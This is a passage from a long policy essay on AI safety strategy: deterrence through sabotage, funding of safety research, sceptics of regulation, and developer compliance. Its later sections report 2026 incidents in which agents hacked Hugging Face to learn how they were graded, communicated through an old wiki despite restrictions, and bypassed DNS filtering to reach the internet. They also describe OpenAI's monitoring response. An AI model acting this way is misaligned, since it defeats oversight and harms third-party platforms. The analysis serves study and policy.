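The clearest recent American proposal is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes. It urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is much warier of military strikes, warning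 that they would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

The United States also lacks a clear policy on attacks against its own AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls this a significant gap and proposes that the government commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Such a policy would discourage the sabotage that MAIM relies on, at least when the target is American.

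*We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a September article in which China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That statement does not threaten to disable any project. Mazarr adds that Chinese experts, by most accounts, do not expect a sudden and profound disadvantage. According to CNAS, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which could cover lines and inspections.

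### Law and legitimacy

Current international law gives MAIM little support. The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Bombing a data centre would be a use of force, and a cyberattack could be one too if it caused similar physical damage. The Charter also forbids threats of force. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful, so a state could break the law by threatening an attack it never carries out.

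The obvious justification for disabling a project is self-defence, which the UN Charter permits when "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a right to act against an imminent attack. The traditional test, from a dispute between the United States and Britain in the 1840s, is that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Training a model is not an armed attack, and a project months away from superintelligence would be hard to describe as an imminent attack.

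Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change. The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the phrase better describes a state seeking total dominance, since its rivals are only defending themselves. But each state would decide for itself when another was seeking dominance, so a principle that let the United States attack a Chinese laboratory would also let China attack an American one.

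Covertly sabotaging a civilian company in peacetime could also violate the other state's sovereignty, even if it causes no physical damage, and the people who carry it out could face prosecution there. The company's staff are civilians, and hospitals and banks may use its computers too. When one state breaches international law, another may sometimes respond with non-violent measures that would otherwise be illegal. But no treaty forbids building superintelligence, so there is usually no breach. A treaty that banned recursions would make them a breach, and could require inspections and agreed penalties before anyone considered sabotage.

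None of this justifies violence by private individuals or groups. Unlike a government, a private attacker cannot reliably state what would provoke an attack, negotiate, check that a project has stopped and then withdraw the threat. Private attackers also answer to nobody for their mistakes. An attack on one company would leave its competitors working and give all of them a reason to become more secretive. It would also be a serious crime against people who mostly intend no harm, some of whom work on making AI safe.

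## The view that money should make safety research arrive first

Laws and threats work by slowing dangerous AI down. Funders can instead pay for the research that would make AI safe, without first having to persuade a legislature or a rival state. Supporters of this approach need not oppose regulation. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, also funds AI policy work in Washington.

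### Why developers pay for too little

Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published method for detecting whether a model has hidden aims would be one. Suppose the method costs $200 million to develop and would save each of five developers $80 million in accident costs. Together they would save $400 million, so the research is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $120 million, so each would rather wait for another to pay. A donor can solve this problem by paying for the research and letting everyone use it.

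Developers fund some safety research, partly because customers want models that follow instructions. They have less reason to fund work that helps only with future systems, or that might show a product is unfit for release. In June 2026, researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus launched a nonprofit called Resolution, which argues that most safety research at the AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". Resolution chose to stay independent partly so that it could raise the alarm more freely if it found only obstacles.

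### Speed and cost

Making a grant is usually much faster than passing legislation, because it needs only a donor and a researcher who wants the job. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder took 12 days to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

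Research also costs far less than a halt, because it does not delay useful AI. With the invented rates used earlier, a worldwide halt would have to last about a year and a half to lower the risk as much as speeding up safety work by half. If a few billion dollars could buy that speed-up, it would be worth far more than its price.

Speeding up safety research is worth less as dangerous AI gets closer. If dangerous AI arrives at a rate of 0.9 a year, the same speed-up is worth only about as much as a six-month halt. Supporters therefore want to spend soon. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

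### How funders steer research

#### Grants to independent groups

The Resolution grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for technical safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The grant funds a search for principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in training will also behave well in situations nobody can test.

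In one line of work, Resolution is looking for proofs that a training method would make unsafe behaviour rare enough, given enough training time and data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models. Resolution therefore plans to prove its results under simplifying assumptions, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

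Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Funders often shape a project before anyone applies. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours (which Coefficient Giving funds), describes grantmakers who think of an organisation that ought to exist and then look for a founder. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is an open call for such founders. Funders can also choose the research question. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* programme offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make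 AI safer, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

#### Public programmes

Governments can pay for research that is too speculative for a company. The British research agency ARIA has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theorists are designing mathematical languages for describing how part of the world works, specifying what counts as safe there, and writing a proof that a given controller stays within those limits. A computer could then check the proof. The programme now aims to have large numbers of AI agents model and verify critical systems in this way, and it is still taking applications for cybersecurity work. Some of its theory projects have closed, while others continue. AISI has separately run the £30 million Alignment Project.

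#### Compute credits and prizes

Developers can give away computing time at little cost to themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, including safeguards that survive retraining meant to remove them. Such retraining is a serious problem for Thinking Machines, which releases open-weight models. A developer's grants will tend to favour questions that matter to the developer, and these credits are useful only to researchers whose work fits Tinker. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants and office space as well as compute, at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

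A prize pays for a result instead of a plan, so the funder does not have to guess who will succeed. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition, which ended in 2025, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI safety. Prizes suit problems whose solutions judges can check, but work less well for long projects because entrants have to cover their own costs until they win.

#### Salaries

Higher salaries can bring researchers into safety work or keep them there. Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, though it does not match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. How quickly funders act also matters. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. They started a new organisation instead, and Brewer thinks a slower funder would probably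 have lost them.

Salaries speed up safety research most when they attract people who would otherwise have worked on making AI more capable or in another field. Resolution's founding team came largely from AISI and Timaeus, where they were already working on safety. For those researchers, the grant's benefit has to come from better resources and closer collaboration.

#### Conditions on money for developers

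Governments and investors could make safety a condition of the much larger sums they give developers. A contract might require an outside audit before each release, or an investor might ask for the right to see internal incident reports. But conditions can also weaken safety, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons suggests. A developer with plenty of other investors can also refuse such conditions, which is a disadvantage compared with ordinary grants.

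### The sums

Safety funding has grown very quickly from a tiny base. 80,000 Hours estimates that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and less than $5 billion in total up to mid-2026. As for development spending, Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed compute contracts worth up to $517 billion within 11 months, most of which is due over the next ten years.

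| Spending | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety, security and building up the field | 2024 | $168 million |
| The same | 2025 | $351 million |
| The same | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |
| All the main philanthropic funders | 2026, expected | About $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic's compute contracts, if spread evenly over ten years | Each year | Up to $52 billion |

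The $1.8 billion total combines some funders' published plans with rough estimates for others. It includes about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The total includes some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another, and it leaves out government programmes and what developers spend on their own safety teams. Even so, one developer's compute bill could be nearly 30 times as large.

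The gap may narrow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That sum covers every cause, from global health to the arts, and depends on AI companies' share prices.

### The people

In September 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Three years earlier the figures were about 300 and 100. The 2025 figures are estimates based on guesses at the number of relevant staff at each of 115 organisations, drawn largely from the organisations' websites.

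The true total is probably higher than 1,100. The method misses people who work on safety at universities and companies without belonging to a safety organisation, and it leaves out several Chinese institutes. It can also undercount staff at the organisations it includes. It counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, while a researcher there counted about 18. Other counts are too high, because some institutes on the list study AI ethics in general and only a fraction of their staff work on advanced AI.

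The number of technical staff had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate would have reached roughly 750 by September 2026. Coefficient Giving's spending was on track to almost triple over a similar period.

### What limits useful spending

#### Trained people

The $1.8 billion expected for 2026 comes to about $1.6 million for each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate. Some of the money covers several years or pays for compute, and the workforce has grown, but the field would still struggle to use much more money without new people. Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

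Experienced researchers who can lead a team are especially scarce. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting people who could have founded other groups. It does not currently plan to hire beginners who need a lot of mentoring. A large grant can therefore speed up this year's research while doing little to train the people who would lead projects in five years, a trade-off that is easier to defend if advanced AI is expected soon.

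Funders need skilled staff as well. In March 2026, perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full-time. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving has sped up by requiring active approval from only one person besides the main investigator for most grants, but this leaves fewer people who could notice a bad grant.

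Good proposals were already scarce when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy. Favaloro, one of its grantmakers, wrote then that staff who looked for missed opportunities had been somewhat surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready to fund.

#### Compute

AI could ease the shortage of people by doing some of the research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, with human researchers choosing the problems and AI systems writing proofs and running experiments. It initially sought $100–150 million and would try to raise at least ten times as much if the approach worked, largely to pay for AI labor. A safety group with a billion-dollar compute budget would compete with AI developers for chips, but it could use the money without hiring hundreds of senior researchers.

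Automated research still needs judgement. Resolution warns that AI is still worse than the best human researchers at choosing research questions, and that some of its mistakes would be very hard to catch. A group could therefore pay for many experiments and learn little from them.

#### Access to frontier models

Money cannot always buy access to the most capable models. Developers increasingly keep a new model to themselves for months, so an outside group that studies only public models may miss dangers that have already appeared inside the companies. Resolution expects that a developer might refuse to share its strongest models with a group that had not invested heavily in security, or might be unable to share them if a government also controlled access. It wants to be large partly to spread the cost of security over many projects, but even with good security, it would still need the developer's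 agreement.

#### Disagreement over what will work

Donors also have to choose between approaches whose value experts disagree about. RESI, a new institute whose founders include cryptographers, wants researchers to define safety precisely and then design systems that guarantee it, rather than rely on testing. In a discussion among safety researchers, Dan Braun complained that jobs and funding favour unambitious work (Braun 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform*). Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, replied that mechanistic interpretability, an ambitious programme that tries to work out the computations inside a model, had probably harmed the field by occupying people who could have done something more useful.

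Spreading the money over several approaches helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a funder backs five, each with a 10% chance of success, and one success would be enough. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 41%. If all five rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be close to 10%. Variety among funders matters for a similar reason. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the philanthropic money expected in 2026, so any line of research it overlooks could go without support. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding other groups, which spreads some funding decisions more widely.

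A few experts doubt that any approach will work in time. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligence is "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions". Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, more money for alignment research would not make safety arrive first, and donors would do better to fund the campaign for a halt. Resolution could end up helping that campaign, because it also looks for evidence that alignment is hard and publicises what it finds.

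## The view that steering development fails or costs more than it saves

Supporters of laws, company rules, threats and research funding disagree about which to use, but they all assume that at least one of these works and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Some sceptics think nobody can steer the development of AI. Others think the drawbacks of steering it outweigh the benefits, or that governments would do better to prepare society for whatever developers build.

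### Rules bind only those who obey them

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gave an early version of the argument from futility. He considered what might stop an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Governments might try to prevent one by legal, financial or military means, but he thought it "not obvious" that they could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the American government would not even try, because stopping American researchers would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first.

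Chalmers did not conclude that steering was hopeless. He thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were people's unwillingness to create one and their efforts to prevent it.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is far more fatalistic. According to Drago's *Technocalvinism*, the company's essay "The future of AI is already written" amounts to telling opponents that they can't beat automation and might as well join in. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, divides the fatalist case into two claims: people discover technologies rather than shape them, and society does not control which technological path it takes. Cases of independent invention, such as Newton and Leibniz each developing calculus, give the first claim some support. If a discovery comes when the groundwork is ready, closing one laboratory mainly changes who makes it.

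Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, give more practical grounds for doubt in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They criticise nonproliferation, meaning any policy that tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licensing, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that rich organisations and states can afford the training, and that the cost keeps falling. Criminals can also ignore a licence requirement. Their follow-up for the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), adds that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI and think nonproliferation can delay its spread by a few months at most.

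Advanced chips are a partial equivalent, though better training methods loosen that bottleneck every year. The argument therefore seems sound as a warning that restrictions leak, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The AI Futures Project accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence but wants to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With the invented rates used earlier, a 13-year halt to dangerous work would lower the risk from 67% to 18%, and a halt of a few months would lower it slightly.

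The historical evidence is also more mixed than the fatalists suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash severely held back nuclear power in many countries, although the technology was useful and engineers knew how to build it. *BOOK DRAFT*, an early draft of a book on ethics and superintelligence, found little cause for optimism in humanity's failure to stop building ever more powerful nuclear weapons. In a related objection to Mechanize, *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that humanity coordinates badly now but could get better at it.

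The West Point reasoning assumes that the danger depends on who builds the system, which is true of foreign domination but not of a developer losing control. It also applies only when one country stops development while others continue.

Mechanize's claim would be clearly wrong if the United States and China both refrained for decades from building a profitable system they knew how to build. A shorter halt would not refute it, since a fatalist could say the system was still inevitable and had only been delayed. But a delay may be enough for someone trying to make superintelligence safe.

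### The price of waiting

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the technology, so his case against long delays carries some weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure most of what kills them.

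His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

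Bostrom then models a risk that falls as safety research advances. In most cases the best delay is a few years or less. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers will learn most when they can study the system itself.

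Economists have found that such results depend heavily on their assumptions. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which a society chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time is very sensitive to how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the society should accept much more risk.

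Supporters of a delay usually reply that it postpones the benefits of AI and does not destroy them. That is true of economic growth and scientific knowledge, which later generations can still enjoy, but people who die during the delay, about 62 million a year at the present rate, would miss the benefits entirely. Supporters therefore have to show that a delay would save more lives than that, on average, by making the technology safer.

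Delaying superintelligence may be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Bostrom's timing model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years of life. Only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are not yet old, so the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year then increases life expectancy only if it lowers that chance by about two percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, or about half a point at the real one.

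The calculation also counts only people alive now. Bostrom chose this limit deliberately, and he notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified if future generations count too. Even for people alive now, average lifespan is an incomplete guide, because by that measure it would be acceptable to kill 97% of them so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. A reader of the paper's forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

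Medical research that uses weaker models can continue under a restriction on the most powerful ones. New treatments also have to pass clinical trials, which take years however quickly an AI designs the drug. Partly for this reason, Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly. If trials remain the bottleneck, delaying the next model would cause fewer deaths than the total that occur during the delay.

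Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and he describes evidence that would justify a longer wait. If a system kept failing safety tests, the best policy in his model would be to keep working on the system. An effective anti-ageing treatment that arrived before superintelligence would also make waiting less harmful, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

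### Who gains power from control

Steering also gives power to the people who do it. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus that moves society towards totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it. A temporary halt could also become permanent.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce would need more and more controls, because other developers soon catch up with any restricted model. It would have to control open-weight releases, then paid access to capable models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They compare this to the American government's past attempts to control encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always have a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal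 investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Licensing can also concentrate the market. If most applications depend on a few approved models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that only the approved companies' own researchers would then have the deep access that much safety research needs.

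Governments also worry about power moving abroad. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). If he is right, a country that slows down alone could lose far more than some economic growth.

These objections are much stronger against some measures than others. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order to withdraw a model could meet all three conditions, whereas a disclosure law passed by a legislature meets few of them. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and in their 2025 essay they call transparency "unconditionally helpful".

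Leaving developers alone can also concentrate power. If the race is winner-take-all, the winning company or state will have more power than any licensing office. The danger of losing the lead is a good reason for a country not to stop development alone, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement that binds its rivals.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would draw the line. If a licensing law stayed narrow for years while AI kept improving, that would be good evidence that control need not keep expanding. For officials who fear losing the lead, similar evidence would be a halt that American inspectors could verify in China.

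### Preparing society instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to nonproliferation is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to change how they worked. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that by "normal" they do not mean mundane.

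Their case for resilience against misuse starts from the limited information available to a model. An attacker might ask one AI to summarise somebody's public profile and another to write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful on its own, and the second model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. A model strict enough to refuse would be useless to honest customers. The main defences are therefore better placed where the attack arrives, with email filters, safer browsers and staff training. To prevent biological attacks, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials.

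Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is cybersecurity. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems under test, and software became safer. They acknowledge that the transition was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from the next one.

Resilience also spreads protection across many defences. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one stolen model or cheaper training method could defeat it and leave a society that had relied on it unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments nevertheless neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

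*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) prompted that reply. Derek Thompson, a journalist, accepts that AI may change the job market slowly but thinks it differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

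### The incidents of 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor were least worried about misalignment. They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk to be zero, much as astronomers' measurements ruled out a possible asteroid strike in 2032. They also argued that organisations would not trust an AI with important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones. For example, an organisation would never give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly.

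AI agents later began to escape their developers' control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, discuss the Hugging Face hack, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Other agents used an old wiki to communicate with each other despite restrictions. Many safety researchers saw these incidents as a crisis for alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan offered what they called a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community.

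By November they were paying more attention to possible discontinuities in the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) launched a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They wrote that alignment is only one of many defences and that resilience, the most neglected, "must become central". They also accepted that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

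The incidents weaken the argument about earning trust, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer had decided whether to rely on them. But better security at Hugging Face would have helped regardless of what the agents were trying to do, as supporters of resilience would expect.

### A system that nobody can stop

Resilience works when people survive the first failure and can repair the damage. It offers little protection against a superintelligence that could defeat every defence at once, the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this idea of superintelligence as incoherent, but they accept that they could be wrong. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open releases and making powerful AI widely available to defenders, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend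 pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. Most of their other measures, including early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not they are right about superintelligence.

Resilience also takes time to build, and restrictions could provide some of that time. If they provide only six months, a government that uses them to repair hospital computers gains more than one that simply waits. Restriction and resilience conflict mainly over open-weight models and wide access.

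Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, argues that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. STABL plans regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

This is a fair test of whether AI can replace researchers, but AI could speed up its own development well before passing it. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests this has begun. If governments got a clear warning only once AI could do the research alone, they might have a few months to change course, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take longer than that to come into force.

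## Do rules and promises change what developers do?

Even a rule or promise that takes effect soon lowers the risk only if developers comply with it, compliance changes what they do, and the change makes a catastrophe less likely. A company could keep its promise to publish test results every year without ever changing a decision because of them. It could also add an expensive safeguard that a capable model easily gets around.

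### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 and 2024 the Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from 16 companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched the material each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator the material showed it had met.

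The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters of a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so the scores measure what companies disclose better than what they do. The companies promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security may prefer to keep the details private. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some companies, since a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

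They are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. These leading developers might have tested their models and published the results without any White House commitment. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can see whether the commitment changed their behavior.

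### Frameworks that became weaker

A developer can also stay in compliance by changing the promise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

Zhu also compared each revision with the company's explanation of it. For 64% of material changes, readers could not have learned from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases the company hinted at the kind of commitment affected, and in the rest it did not mention the change. Companies failed to explain weakened commitments clearly more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%).

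| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share of changes not clearly explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
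| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No explanation published |

Some of the lost details would be useful now. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave a doubling of the earlier pace as an example. The company removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Evaluators can check a threshold that includes a number, as METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic shows. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what rivals did, but it did not mention that it was also dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

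These results warrant some caution. Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the share without a clear explanation fell from 64% to 49%. A weaker commitment is also not always worse, because a company may have good reason to drop a test that is no longer informative.

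SB 53's duty to explain material changes took effect in January 2026. The share of changes without a clear explanation was 60% in revisions before that date and 67% after it. With only eight explained revisions in all, the increase does not show that the law made things worse, but Zhu found no sign of improvement. Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar weakness, since it requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but not an entry for every commitment.

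### Compliance with California's law

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. According to Fortune (2026), the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, considered the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

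If Johnston is right about the law, most companies could comply without changing much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and voluntary rules, supports this view. Modest state bills that matched what the industry already did became law, while more demanding ones did not. High compliance with such a law would suggest that companies are honest, but it would be weak evidence that the law had made anyone more careful.

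SB 53 has at least led Anthropic and OpenAI to write legal compliance frameworks, separate from their older safety policies. Anthropic's includes an itemised list of changes, which goes further than the law requires. However, the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the list against them.

xAI's June 2026 revision looks like a harder case for the law. Zhu found no published explanation for its 44 material changes. SB 53 does not define a "material modification", so the attorney general would have to show that these changes amounted to one before penalising the company.

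Weak enforcement can make it rational for developers to withhold information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this problem with laws that require developers to disclose their training data. An honest disclosure might expose a developer to a copyright or privacy claim far more expensive than the penalty for not disclosing. Developers could have a similar reason not to report a safety incident fully if the report would help a victim sue.

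### OpenAI's pauses

The clearest changes in conduct came in 2026 from OpenAI, which twice halted part of its work on its most capable models.

#### The pause announced in August

After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a safer way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then in development, might have critical hacking abilities.

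OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both developments as reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to test their safeguards and look for evidence of alignment.

OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. Before the hack, it mainly monitored frontier training runs and its own staff's use of frontier models, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something.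 If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. That is a lot for a company short of chips to devote to a precaution that customers will never see.

#### The pause in September

A month after OpenAI announced these safeguards, an agent got past the new restrictions on internet access. On 20 September it was doing a search task in training, with access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect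 any attempt that succeeded.

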